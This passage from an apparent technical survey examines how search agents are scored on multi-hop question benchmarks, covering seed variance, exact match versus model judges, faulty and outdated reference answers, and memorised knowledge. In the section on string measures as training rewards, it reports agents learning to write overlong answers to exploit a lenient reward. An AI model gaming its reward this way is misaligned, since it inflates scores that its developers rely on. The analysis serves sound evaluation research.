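Scores also vary between training runs. Jayadas and colleagues trained three agents with each reward, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training data and the agent's random choices. On the same 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks, agents trained with the same reward differed by 3.0 to 5.2 points in average exact match. Adding test questions would not remove these differences, because the trained agents really do differ. Researchers who train only one agent with each method can easily mistake a lucky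 seed for a better method.

They also saved each agent every ten training steps and reported the version that scored best on the same questions they used for the final score. Picking the best of 18 or more noisy scores inflates the result, and the intervals above don't account for this.

### The mix of hops

MuSiQue scores depend heavily on how many questions with each number of hops a subset contains. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested on the full development set, which has about three times as many two-hop questions as four-hop ones, but trained on 512 questions of each type. An evaluator might well use equal numbers for testing too, to measure performance on four-hop questions more precisely.

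The step-by-step model that Trivedi and colleagues tested in 2021 did much worse on longer questions. Weighting its F1 on two-, three- and four-hop questions by the number of each in the development set gives

$$\frac{1252 \times 57.9 + 760 \times 47.9 + 405 \times 28.1}{2417} = 49.8$$

With equal numbers of questions of each length, the overall score is the plain average of the three scores, 44.6, which is 5.2 points lower for the same model. The model that read everything at once scored around 42 at every length, so the mix of lengths also affects the comparison between the two models.

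| Questions in the subset | Step-by-step model, F1 | Lead over the model that reads everything at once (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-hop only | 57.9 | about 16 |
| Development set's mix | 49.8 | about 8 |
| Equal numbers of each length | 44.6 | about 3 |
| Four-hop only | 28.1 | about −14 |

A random 500 questions will contain around 84 four-hop questions, give or take 15, so chance alone won't change the mix of hop counts much. Matching the development set's proportions would narrow the margin of error at 50% accuracy only from ±4.4 to about ±4.3 percentage points. The larger risk is that an evaluator changes the mix, either on purpose or by applying a filter that removes more long questions than short ones, and then compares the result with full-set scores.

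### Making a subset reusable

*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (2026) documents its sample well. It compares search services on 100 questions from SealQA-Hard, a benchmark of questions for which search results often conflict or don't help. Each question has an identifier computed from its text. The sample keeps the benchmark's proportions of topics, of fast- and slow-changing answers, and of conflicting and unhelpful results. The paper gives the random seed, 20260509, and names the file that lists the selected questions, so anyone with that file can test another agent on the same 100. With so few questions, the margin of error at 50% accuracy is still almost ±10 points.

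Identifying the subset takes the list of questions as well as the seed, because the same seed can pick different questions if the file is in a different order or the sampling code has changed. Shin and colleagues avoided part of this problem by sorting the questions by a fixed hash, a number computed from each question, and taking the first 512 eligible questions of each length. An evaluator who later wants 1,000 questions can keep the original 512 and continue down the sorted list.

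A report that filters the questions should state the rule and the number of questions before and after filtering, separately for each model if the rule depends on the model. For MuSiQue, it should also give the number of questions and the score for each hop count, so that readers can recalculate the total for any mix of hop counts. It should give an uncertainty interval for the score and say whether the interval accounts for the choice of questions, repeated runs or separately trained agents.

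The most useful addition is the agent's answer to every question. Xiong and Zhang plan to release their agent's answers and the full record of each run. Someone testing a new agent on the same copy of Wikipedia could then count the questions on which the two agents disagree, without rerunning the old one.

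## How answers are graded

The same answer can get different grades from different graders. Papers on search agents mostly use string measures, which compare the words of the answer with those of the reference answer, or a model judge, which is supposed to compare the meanings of the two answers.

### Exact match and token F1

Harnesses normalise both texts before comparing them. Zheng and colleagues convert everything to lowercase and remove punctuation, and many harnesses also drop "a", "an" and "the". If $N(a)$ is the normalised answer and $R$ is the set of reference answers, including any stored alternatives, then exact match is

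$$\mathrm{EM}(a,R)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } N(a)=N(r)\text{ for some } r\in R\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words:

$$F_1=\frac{2w}{|a|+|r|}$$

Here $w$ is the number of words that the answer and the reference have in common, and $|a|$ and $|r|$ are their lengths in words. The formula is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer).

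A third measure, cover exact match, checks only whether the answer contains the reference. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use it in *R1-Searcher* to score an agent they trained to search Wikipedia. The table applies all three measures to possible answers to the Billy Giles question, assuming that "pound sterling" is the only stored answer and that the harness keeps "the".

| Agent's answer | Is it right? | Exact match | Token F1 | Cover exact match |
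|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pound sterling | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Billy Giles died in Belfast, where people use the pound sterling. | Yes | 0 | 0.31 | 1 |
| British pounds | Yes | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Egyptian pound | No | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| It is either the euro or the pound sterling. | Undecided | 0 | 0.36 | 1 |

The full sentence has eleven words, two of which are in the reference, so its F1 is about 0.31. A wrong currency that shares one word with the reference scores higher. Dates have the same problem, since "October 2, 2018" gets 0.67 against a reference of "October 23, 2018".

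String-matching measures penalise agents that answer in full sentences, even when the answer is correct. If the reference is two words long, a twenty-word answer containing both has an F1 of 0.18. Agents trained on these question sets learn to reply in a word or two, while general-purpose models often add an explanation, as Claude Sonnet 4 did even when told to give only the answer. Comparing the two by exact match therefore partly measures how briefly they reply.

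Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared automatic grading with human judgment on 141 short answers from two language models. People judged 115 of the answers correct. Exact match rejected 48 of those 115 and accepted none of the wrong ones, so it would give an accuracy of 48%, compared with 82% by human judgment. Cover exact match rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 of the 26 wrong ones. Some of the rejected correct answers were paraphrases, and others were rejected because the reference answer was incomplete or partly wrong.

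### String measures as training rewards

Researchers also use these measures to reward agents during training, where a loophole does more damage because the agent can learn to exploit it. In early experiments, Sun and colleagues rewarded exact match and found that their agent tended to write overlong answers, which raised its chance of including the right one. They switched to token F1, which lowers the reward for every unnecessary word.

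Their account is puzzling, because a long answer that contains the reference still fails exact match as they define it for evaluation. Cover exact match, which checks only whether the answer contains the reference, would encourage long answers, so their early reward may have worked more like that. Song and colleagues compared the three rewards on one 7-billion-parameter model and found that cover exact match led to long responses full of extraneous information, while exact match made them shorter.

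In tests by Song and colleagues, an agent trained with exact match as the reward did worse than one trained with F1. Their exact-match scores on 2WikiMultihopQA were 29.0% and 55.4%, respectively, but the gap on HotpotQA was only three points. Song and colleagues suggest that exact match is too strict a reward for open-ended answers, but it can work, since Jin and colleagues used it to train Search-R1. If each of these results comes from one training run, part of the difference could also be due to chance.

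### Model judges

A model judge receives the question, the reference answer and the agent's final answer, with instructions for comparing them. Song and colleagues use a short prompt to ask GPT-4o-mini whether the prediction "fully aligns with the meaning and key information" of the reference answer. The judge replies True or False, and the score is the share of answers judged True. SimpleQA's prompt is about 960 words long and includes examples of each grade. Its judge returns the grade as a single letter.

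Judges should accept "British pounds" when the reference answer is "pound sterling". They usually have no search tool, so if the reference answer is wrong, a judge that follows its instructions will mark a correct answer wrong.

Three groups report both kinds of score for the same agent. Zheng et al. and Song et al. both used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, while Zhang, Niu et al. (2025), in *A²Search*, used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The *A²Search* agent can give several answers to one question, so its F1 is calculated over whole answers instead of words.

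| Agent and question set | String measure | String score | Judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher, Natural Questions | Token F1 | 39.6 | 61.9 |
| DeepResearcher, HotpotQA | Token F1 | 52.8 | 64.3 |
| DeepResearcher, MuSiQue | Token F1 | 27.1 | 29.3 |
| R1-Searcher, HotpotQA | Cover exact match | 65.4 | 75.0 |
| R1-Searcher, MuSiQue | Cover exact match | 28.2 | 31.4 |
| A²Search, average of four multi-hop sets | Exact match | 48.4 | 62.7 |

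The gaps range from 2 to 22 points, so no fixed correction converts one kind of score into the other. They are small on MuSiQue, probably because the agents got most of its questions wrong. That leaves fewer correct answers for a string measure to mark wrong, and token F1 gives some credit to wrong answers. Zheng and colleagues ran a model on MuSiQue without retrieval, and it scored higher by F1 (8.5) than by the judge (7.4).

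Changing the grader can also change which agent scores higher. On Natural Questions, a version of Search-R1 beats DeepResearcher on token F1, 45.4 to 39.6, but loses 60.0 to 61.9 when the judge grades the answers. The same reversal happens on HotpotQA.

The largest reversal is in Song and colleagues' results for 2WikiMultihopQA. IRCoT, a method that prompts a model to alternate reasoning and retrieval, scored 49.2% by cover exact match, compared with 34.8% for the same model answering without retrieval. The judge gave IRCoT 11.4% and the model without retrieval 34.6%. Nearly a third of the dataset's answers are "yes" or "no", and a long piece of reasoning is likely to contain "no" somewhere, if only inside another word. That may be why IRCoT scored so much higher by cover exact match.

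### How often judges are wrong

Most checks of model judges find few errors. Wei and colleagues read 300 responses that SimpleQA's grader had marked, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two of its grades. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports 98.0% agreement between its judge and human labels on questions with a single answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), graders built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 responses, using a prompt adapted from SimpleQA's.

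In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people and a Gemini 2.5 Flash judge graded the same 400 short answers. Every pair of graders had a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The judge therefore agreed with each person about as closely as the two people agreed with each other.

These people checked answers against the reference answer, as the judge does. Feng and colleagues instead had annotators look up the facts themselves. The answers came from five older systems, including ChatGPT and New Bing, and the questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. The study compared eight graders with the annotators' verdicts on 384 of these answers. An ordinary correct-or-incorrect judge rejected about 20% of the factually correct answers and accepted about 3% of the wrong ones. Exact match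 rejected about 82% of the correct ones.

The two kinds of study are consistent, because a judge can be very good at comparing an answer with the reference and still reject many true answers when the references are outdated or incomplete. Natural Questions and TriviaQA probably have more such references than SimpleQA, whose questions had to have a single answer that would not change, so the 20% figure shouldn't be applied to SimpleQA.

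If a judge rejects a share $s$ of correct answers and accepts a share $l$ of wrong ones, an agent whose true accuracy is $A$ gets a score of

$$A(1-s)+(1-A)\,l$$

With Feng and colleagues' error rates, agents that answer 60% and 50% of questions correctly would score about 49% and 41%. The judge's errors shrink the gap from 10 points to just under 8 but keep the order, assuming the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate for both agents.

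That may not hold for strong models. *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a study of riddles from many cultures, found that its two judges were most lenient towards the best models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected. Each judge also rejected 25–29% of the valid answers that differed from the expected one. The judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so averaging their grades would not remove most of them. Error rates are probably lower on factual questions, which leave less room for interpretation than riddles.

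Letting the grader look things up helps when the reference answers are incomplete. Feng and colleagues' grader accepts answers that match a reference, unless they contain a material error, and otherwise consults notes from Wikipedia. It rejected about 8% of correct answers, but it also accepted about 7% of wrong ones, more than the ordinary judge. It cost $0.0034 per answer, compared with $0.0008 for the ordinary judge, so grading all of MuSiQue's development questions would cost about $8 instead of $2. The ordinary judge was more accurate on answers that the dataset's labels marked correct, so looking things up is worthwhile mainly where the references are poor.

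### SimpleQA's three grades

SimpleQA's grader marks a response as correct if it fully contains the reference answer without contradicting it, incorrect if it contradicts the reference in any way, and "not attempted" if it does neither. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup (Wout Weghorst). "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect because it also names a wrong player, while a reply telling the user to browse the internet is not attempted.

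The F-score is the harmonic mean of SimpleQA's two measures, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly ("overall correct") and its share among the questions that it tried ("correct given attempted"). If $c$, $i$ and $n$ are the numbers of correct, incorrect and not-attempted responses, it simplifies to

$$F=\frac{2c}{2c+2i+n}$$

A wrong answer adds 2 to the denominator and an abstention adds 1, so the F-score penalises errors more than abstentions, but only mildly. Wei and colleagues also suggest a score that takes off $p$ points for each wrong answer:

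$$S_p=\frac{c-p\,i}{c+i+n}$$

With $p=1$, this reverses the order of two of the models that they tested in 2024.

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (%) | 38.2 | 28.9 |
| Incorrect (%) | 60.8 | 36.1 |
| Not attempted (%) | 1.0 | 35.0 |
| Correct given attempted (%) | 38.6 | 44.5 |
| F-score | 38.4 | 35.0 |
| One point off per wrong answer | −22.6 | −7.2 |

GPT-4o answered more questions correctly, whether by knowing or guessing, and Claude gave far fewer wrong answers. Claude scores higher if the penalty $p$ for a wrong answer is above about 0.38 points. If $p$ is 1, a model that declined every question would score 0 and beat both. The right value of $p$ depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, which the benchmark doesn't determine.

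The F-score also rewards guessing. Wei and colleagues show that a model always gains, on average, by answering when it has more than a 50% chance of being right. The real threshold is lower. Suppose a model has $c$ correct, $i$ incorrect and $n$ unattempted questions, is deciding about one more, and has a probability $q$ of getting it right. Guessing raises its expected score if

$$\frac{2c+2q}{2c+2i+n+2}>\frac{2c}{2c+2i+n+1}$$

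which rearranges to

$$q>\frac{c}{2c+2i+n+1}$$

A guess can be expected to raise the F-score if its chance of being right, $q$, is more than half the F-score the model would get by declining. At Claude's F-score of 35.0, that threshold is about 17.5%. If Claude had guessed on all the questions it declined and got 20% of them right, its F-score would have risen from 35.0 to 35.9, while its score with one point off per error would have fallen from −7.2 to −28.2. Under $S_p$, which takes off $p$ points per error, a guess raises the expected score only when $q$ exceeds $p/(1+p)$, which is 50% for $p=1$ and 90% for $p=9$.

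### The revised grader in SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues kept the three grades and the F-score but changed the grading prompt. The old grader contradicted itself most often on a few types of response. Some were correct but included extra detail, such as one that named the right governor of Assam for part of 1949 and added when his term ended. Others gave approximate numbers, claimed that the information didn't exist, or avoided committing to an answer.

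The old grading prompt required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure. This is ambiguous for round numbers, since 200 can have one significant figure or three, which may be why the grader was inconsistent about 180 stars per hour. Haas and colleagues instead added an acceptable range to each suitable reference answer. Counts up to 50 must match exactly. Quantities up to about 10,000 generally get a margin of 1%, and larger ones get 5%.

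One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the reference answer is 8,282. The old grader marked 8,333 as wrong, but the new range, 8,199 to 8,365, includes it. The new ranges can also be stricter. For a reference answer of "120k", the old prompt accepted 124k, while the new one accepts nothing above 122k. If the star question had the usual 1% margin, 180 would now be wrong.

Under the new prompt, the grader should ignore extra information that doesn't contradict the reference. If a response discusses several candidate answers, the grader marks the response's final choice. A response that doesn't settle on one counts as not attempted. Under the old prompt, the grader was to mark a list of possible answers incorrect even when it included the right one, so a model that lists guesses now loses slightly less under the F-score.

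Haas and colleagues also added examples of responses that count as abstentions, including one that reports finding no information and one that attributes the failure to the provided text. Search agents often give such responses when a search fails, so these examples matter for agents even though the benchmark is meant for models without tools.

### Abstentions by an agent that can search

A search agent may abstain because the search engine returned nothing useful, a page would not load, two sources disagreed, or the agent stopped after one poor query. All of these abstentions get the same grade, so an evaluator needs the record of the run to tell whether a tool failed or the agent was being careful.

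Abstaining is sometimes the best response. If an agent searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia that doesn't contain the needed fact, reporting that it found no answer is accurate. Zheng and colleagues saw DeepResearcher decline to answer in such cases and noted that current question-answering measures don't account for this behaviour.

Multi-hop scoring usually treats declining to answer the same as answering wrongly. Exact match gives 0 to both "I don't know" and a wrong name, and the judges in the table of paired scores mark answers only as right or wrong. If two agents each answer 200 of 500 MuSiQue questions correctly, but the first gets the remaining 300 wrong while the second gets 100 wrong and declines 200, both score 40%. Their F-scores would be 40 and 50, and with one point off per wrong answer they would score −20 and +20.

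This omission comes partly from older benchmarks. HotpotQA and MuSiQue came with a stored answer for every question and string-based metrics, and researchers keep the same scoring so they can compare new agents with old ones. MuSiQue also has unanswerable versions of its questions, which reward a model for noticing missing evidence, but these don't suit search agents.

Training reinforces the habit of answering. DeepResearcher's reward is token F1, so an agent that declines to answer scores zero, while a wrong guess that shares a word with the reference gets partial credit. An agent trained this way has no reason to abstain, so a low abstention rate is a poor indication of how often it found good evidence.

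Researchers could cheaply regrade saved multi-hop answers with a three-grade prompt. This would separate wrong answers from abstentions and unfinished runs, but it could not identify guesses by an agent prompted or trained to always answer.

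## Questions with several right answers and reference answers that are wrong

String measures and model judges both score an agent's answer by comparing it with the reference answer. An agent can therefore lose a point for a correct answer if the reference is wrong or includes only one of several right answers.

A question's wording may not make clear what kind of answer is needed. For example, for the 2WikiMultihopQA question of where Hayranidil Kadın's husband died, the reference answer is Constantinople, but the Çırağan Palace, a building there, is also correct.

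A question can have several right answers when a name or description in it fits more than one thing. PopQA includes the question "Who is the author of Rage?", but at least five books have that title, according to the error analysis in *Co-LMLM* (2026), a paper on language models that look up facts as they write.

A question can have several right answers when sources disagree. *MARCH* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of ambiguous multi-hop questions, gives the example of asking for the capital of the country with Europe's highest mountain. Some sources name Mount Elbrus and others Mont Blanc, so the answer could be Moscow, Paris or Rome.

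A reference answer can become wrong if the facts change after it is recorded. The SelfAware question set, released in 2023, gives China as the most populous country, but *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is now India.

Some reference answers are wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found a school arithmetic problem that says someone has 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags they have. The reference answer is 2, the number of cookies in each bag.

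### How many Germans live in Brazil?

One question can have several of these faults. A four-hop MuSiQue question asks how many Germans live in Brazil, but it identifies Brazil only as a former colony of the country that Prazeres is in (Portugal), on the same continent as Aruba. The reference answer is 5 million.

"Germans" in the question could mean German citizens, people born in Germany, or Brazilians with German ancestors. The reference answer, five million, only makes sense as a count of ancestry, since the other two groups are far smaller. That count depends on its year and on how far back it traces ancestry, but the question gives neither a definition nor a year. An agent that finds a newer estimate, or the number of German citizens, has a defensible answer but gets no credit.

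The first step is also doubtful. MuSiQue puts Aruba in South America, but many sources count the Caribbean islands as part of North America. An agent that follows those sources would look for a Portuguese colony in North America and might not recover.

### Answers that change

Jiang and colleagues searched five older question sets for outdated answers. A language model picked out the time-sensitive questions, and an automated search looked up the current answer to each. As of July 2025, the stored answer was out of date for 24% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, 37% in TriviaQA and 64% in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The outdated share of each full set is smaller, because the answers to most factual questions don't change. People checked a sample of the lookups and found about 10% wrong, so some of the apparent changes are probably errors.

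SimpleQA's rules excluded questions whose answers might change, but MuSiQue had no such rule, and some of its single-step questions come from Natural Questions. Neither benchmark was among the five, so their rates are unknown.

Outdated reference answers probably lower an agent's score more on the live web than on an old copy of Wikipedia, because the old copy is more likely to agree with them. Jiang and colleagues found something similar with BoolQ, which supplies a passage with each question. They calculated the share of a model's answers that matched current facts minus the share that matched the benchmark. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the difference was +2.7 points without the passages and −12.2 points with them, because the old passages pulled the model towards old answers.

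### Why joining questions multiplies the faults

If a share $f$ of single-step questions is faulty, and the faults are independent, the share of $k$-step questions with at least one fault is

$$1-(1-f)^k$$

which is why Trivedi and colleagues filtered their single-step questions first. Some weak links remain. Bänziger and colleagues checked whether each intermediate answer appears in both of the paragraphs that it is supposed to connect. On MuSiQue's straight-chain questions, 189 of 3,126 intermediate answers (6%) were missing from at least one, which affected 9% of the questions. For 2WikiMultihopQA the figure was 1.4% of intermediate answers. The test only looked for the words of the name, so it also counted cases where a paragraph used a different name for the same thing.

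*Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* checked whether the paragraphs contain the needed facts. In about 9% of MuSiQue's steps, the search returned the recorded paragraph, but a model judge found that the fact wasn't there. At that rate, 17% of two-step questions and 31% of four-step questions would have at least one such step. The judge was somewhat too strict, so the true rates are probably lower. A missing fact doesn't make the reference answer wrong, since an agent may find the fact on another page.

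Reusing questions spreads any errors in their labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from older datasets in newer ones, sometimes in many variants, because nobody had rechecked the original labels. MuSiQue also reuses its single-step questions, so one wrong label can affect many multi-hop questions.

Ambiguity also multiplies with each step. In a three-step question with two valid readings at each step, an agent could follow up to eight paths. Some ambiguities appear only after an earlier one is resolved a certain way. Park and colleagues ask for the best-selling pickup sold by the company that makes the "Mustang". The company could be Ford, which makes the car and sells pickup trucks, or Fender, which makes the guitar and sells the electronic part called a pickup. An agent that considers only the car will miss the second meaning of "pickup". Park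 and colleagues also found that the MuSiQue questions that four language models agreed were ambiguous had 2.44 hops on average, compared with 2.07 for the unambiguous ones.

### One answer in 20 paragraphs, several on the web

In one MuSiQue question, the model must identify who called the most influential figure in Islamic philosophy one of the greatest thinkers. The reference answer is George Sarton, who wrote this about Avicenna, but the question doesn't name the philosopher. In the original task, the model only has to choose among the people in its 20 paragraphs, and one of them may fit far better than the rest. An agent searching all of Wikipedia can also find Oliver Leaman, who described Mulla Sadra as the most important thinker.

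Phrases like "the most influential figure" or "the owner of the record label" often match one thing in a small set of documents but several in a large one. A larger set removes some shortcuts, but it can also add right answers that the benchmark doesn't list.

### How A²Search found other valid answers

In *A²Search*, Zhang and colleagues estimated how common questions with several right answers are, to train an agent that gives more than one answer when the evidence supports it. They used all 19,938 training questions from MuSiQue and 15,000 each from 2WikiMultihopQA and Natural Questions, for a total of 49,938.

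1. Sampling: Five search agents, two trained by Chen and colleagues' method and three by Jin and colleagues', each tried every question 16 times. They searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. This produced about 4 million runs.
2. Filtering: A model judge discarded answers that meant the same as the reference answer. If an agent never gave the reference answer to a question in 16 tries, all its runs on that question were dropped, on the assumption that it couldn't solve the question. After removing duplicates, 208,829 runs remained.
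3. Checking the evidence: Four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini) read each run and judged whether its evidence supported the answer fully, partly or not at all. Zhang and colleagues kept a run if at least three of the four chose "fully", which left 19,529.
4. Grouping: Claude 3.7 Sonnet merged different wordings of the same answer, such as "five" and "5".

At least one other valid answer was found for 19.0% of the questions. The rate was 27.6% for MuSiQue, 19.3% for Natural Questions and 7.2% for 2WikiMultihopQA.

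Because of the filter, this is a count of questions with additional right answers, not of questions with wrong reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, the agents will rarely produce it, so the filter discards their runs. None of the 80 attempts matched the reference answer on 13.2% of the questions. Some of those questions must be hard and others mislabelled, but the procedure can't separate the two.

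### How far to trust the estimate

Two of the paper's authors checked 100 randomly chosen answers at each possible voting threshold. The last column below is the number of runs multiplied by the share they accepted.

| Verifiers that had to agree | Runs kept | Accepted by the human checkers (%) | Estimated number of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 56,986 | 64 | 36,500 |
| 2 of 4 | 36,096 | 79 | 28,500 |
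| 3 of 4 | 19,529 | 96 | 18,700 |
| 4 of 4 | 9,655 | 99 | 9,600 |

The 96% is good evidence that most of the kept answers are defensible, although with 100 answers the uncertainty range is about 90% to 98%. The table also suggests that the threshold of three discarded about half the answers the checkers would have accepted, so the 19.0% could be too low by the checkers' standard.

But the checkers had a stake in the result, and the paper gives no separate figure for MuSiQue, whose questions are probably the hardest to check. Three people verified the answers in *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025), a set of multi-hop questions, and agreed less on the ambiguous questions than on the unambiguous ones.

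Zhang and colleagues' standard may also be too loose. They count the Çırağan Palace as another answer to the question about Hayranidil Kadın's husband, though many people would call it the same answer in more detail. Human labels have similar problems. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) rechecked questions from AmbigQA, a version of Natural Questions to which people had added alternative answers. For a question about the latest version of the iPhone's software, the annotators had listed separate readings for 2014, 2016 and 2017. The paper classed the question as unambiguous, because "latest" has one answer and adding a year changes the question.

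Park and colleagues' figures for MuSiQue vary even more with the definition of ambiguity. All four of their models flagged 38% of its questions as containing a name or term with several possible meanings. They then looked up an answer for each reading, dropped questions whose readings led to the same answer, and had three models check the rest. Only 3% of the questions remained. That figure is too low because some questions were dropped for lack of evidence, but many ambiguous words evidently make no difference to the answer.

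Most evaluations use MuSiQue's development set, where Zhang and colleagues found that 19.7% of questions were ambiguous, a lower rate than in the training set. But they sampled six attempts for this estimate instead of 16 per agent, and fewer attempts make finding another answer less likely, so the development questions could be just as ambiguous as the training ones. The same check gave 11.1% for HotpotQA, 8.6% for 2WikiMultihopQA and 8.0% for Bamboogle.

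### Scoring several answers

Zhang and colleagues score an agent by answer-level F1, which counts whole answers where token F1 counts words. If the agent gives $m$ answers, the benchmark stores $r$, and $h$ of the stored answers are among those given, then

$$\mathrm{AnsF1}=\frac{2h}{m+r}$$

Another MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, has released records on several labels. The reference answer is Warner Music Group, but Zhang and colleagues also found evidence for Sony Music Entertainment.

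| Agent's answer | Score if only Warner is stored | Score if both are stored |
|---|---|---|
| Warner | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Sony | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Warner and Sony | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Warner, Sony and a wrong company | 0.50 | 0.80 |

When the reference stores both answers, an agent's score no longer depends on which one it happened to find. An agent that stops at one answer also scores lower, so these scores aren't comparable with scores from a reference that stores only one.

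In training, a run that gave at least one stored answer earned a reward of

$$R = 1-\alpha(1-\mathrm{AnsF1})$$

with $\alpha=0.4$. When Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, wrong extras cost little and the agent learned to list many answers. At 0.8 it settled on almost exactly one. How many answers an agent gives therefore depends on the reward as well as on the question.

On MuSiQue, scored against the original reference answers, the 7-billion-parameter version of the agent gave an average of 2.26 answers per question, and the reference answer was among them 34.8% of the time. Its answer-level F1 was 30.1, compared with 25.4 for an agent trained on the same questions with only the original answers. Giving more answers explains part of the gain in coverage, but F1 penalises extra answers, so the agent does seem to have learned something useful. On AmbigQA, which includes alternative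 answers in its references, the lead was smaller, at 48.1 to 44.6. These results don't show how much existing agents' MuSiQue scores would rise if graders accepted the alternatives.

### The ceiling

Suppose an agent always finds a true answer but gives only one. Let $w$ be the share of questions with wrong reference answers, $a$ the share with additional right answers, and $s$ the chance that the agent picks the stored one in those cases. If it never matches a wrong reference answer, its score is

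$$C = 1-w-a(1-s)$$

For MuSiQue's development set, setting $a$ to 19.7%, $s$ to one half and $w$ to zero gives a ceiling of 90%. If the agent picks the stored answer 80% of the time instead of half, the ceiling is 96%. Wrong reference answers would lower both figures, but nobody seems to have measured how many there are. When Trivedi and colleagues gave people the 20 paragraphs, the F1 was only 88.6, even counting whichever of three people's answers best matched the reference. Differences in wording account for some of the loss.

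For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of the questions, or roughly 130, are faulty. An agent that scores 95% has 216 answers marked wrong, so faulty questions could account for up to 60% of its apparent errors. Its error rate on the sound questions is 2.1% if it missed all the faulty ones and 5.2% if its answers matched all the faulty references, and the score alone isn't enough to narrow that range. The 3% estimate is also uncertain, since 28 faults in 1,000 questions are compatible with a rate between about 2% and 4%.

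Small differences between scores near 100% are very weak evidence that one agent is better than another. DeepSeek's two models scored 97.1% and 96.8% on SimpleQA, a difference of 13 questions. Two agents that did equally well on the sound questions would differ by 0.9 points if one matched 40% of the faulty references and the other 10%. An agent might match more faulty references just by trusting Wikipedia, where the trainers found many of their answers. The cleaning behind SimpleQA Verified should reduce this problem, but probably doesn't remove it.

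Vendrow and colleagues ran several leading models on 250 HotpotQA questions as a reading test, with the paragraphs supplied, and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They discarded 66 questions as badly posed, often because nobody could list every acceptable answer, and corrected the reference answers to six more. These changes removed about 91% of the models' errors on average. The check would have missed faulty questions on which every model matched the reference answer, so the true number of faults may be higher.

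### When rankings survive

Faulty questions often lower every agent's score without changing the ranking, because all the agents face the same questions. Suppose two agents find a valid answer to 62% and 60% of MuSiQue's questions, and when a question has several valid answers, each agent picks the stored one half the time. With 19.7% of questions ambiguous, they score 55.9% and 54.1%. The gap shrinks slightly, but the better agent stays ahead.

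The argument fails when one agent matches the labels more often than the other for reasons unrelated to accuracy. If the better agent picks the stored answer 40% of the time and the other agent picks it 70% of the time, the better agent scores 54.7% and the other scores 56.5%.

Training on the benchmark's own questions could cause such a difference. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), which tests how well models control the running time of code, discusses earlier evidence that rankings can change when models have learned the labellers' systematic mistakes from training data, and that more capable models reproduce those mistakes better. Agents trained on MuSiQue's training questions, such as those of Chen and colleagues, could learn habits like whether to name a city or a building. These habits could carry over to the development set, which was built from the same sources with the same methods.

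Outdated reference answers can also penalise the model with more current knowledge. On Jiang and colleagues' time-sensitive Natural Questions, 24% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were up to date but marked wrong, compared with 10% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

*BenchMarker* (2026) measured the effect of badly written questions on the rankings of ten models across 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. Removing those questions moved models by up to two places, a larger change than when the same number were removed at random. The effect may differ for short-answer questions, but a lead of a point or two could clearly disappear if badly written questions were removed.

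Anyone comparing two strong agents can find out how much of the lead comes from wrong or incomplete reference answers by reading, by hand, the questions on which the agents disagree. This takes fairly little work, since there may be only about 100 such questions out of 500.

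## Questions the model can answer without searching

A search agent can score on a question without searching if the model already knows the answer. Such questions can raise the agent's score without testing retrieval. When a benchmark contains many of them, the problem is called knowledge leakage.

### How facts get into memory

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text, which normally includes Wikipedia and many sites that copy or paraphrase it. The model has more chances to learn facts that appear often, which is why the obscure step in the Billy Giles question is his place of death. HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue all draw on Wikipedia, so most of the evidence was probably in the models' training text.

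A public benchmark also becomes easier to answer from memory over time. Newer and larger models remember more, and some copies of the questions in papers, code repositories and later datasets end up in training data. The table gives exact-match scores for three models that saw only the question. The first score comes from Chen and colleagues, the second from *LastingBench* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), and the third from *Retrieval as Reasoning* (Ming, Li and colleagues, 2026).

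| Model, without search | HotpotQA (%) | 2WikiMultihopQA (%) | MuSiQue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 19.2 | 25.8 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 35 | 27 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44.2 | 54.6 | 37.2 |

The three groups used different samples and prompts, and the models differ in size as well as age, so this is only a rough measure of how the benchmark has aged. Ming and colleagues also used the first 500 questions of each set instead of a random sample. Even so, 37.2% is high for a benchmark on which a model given only the question scored 4.6 F1 in 2021.

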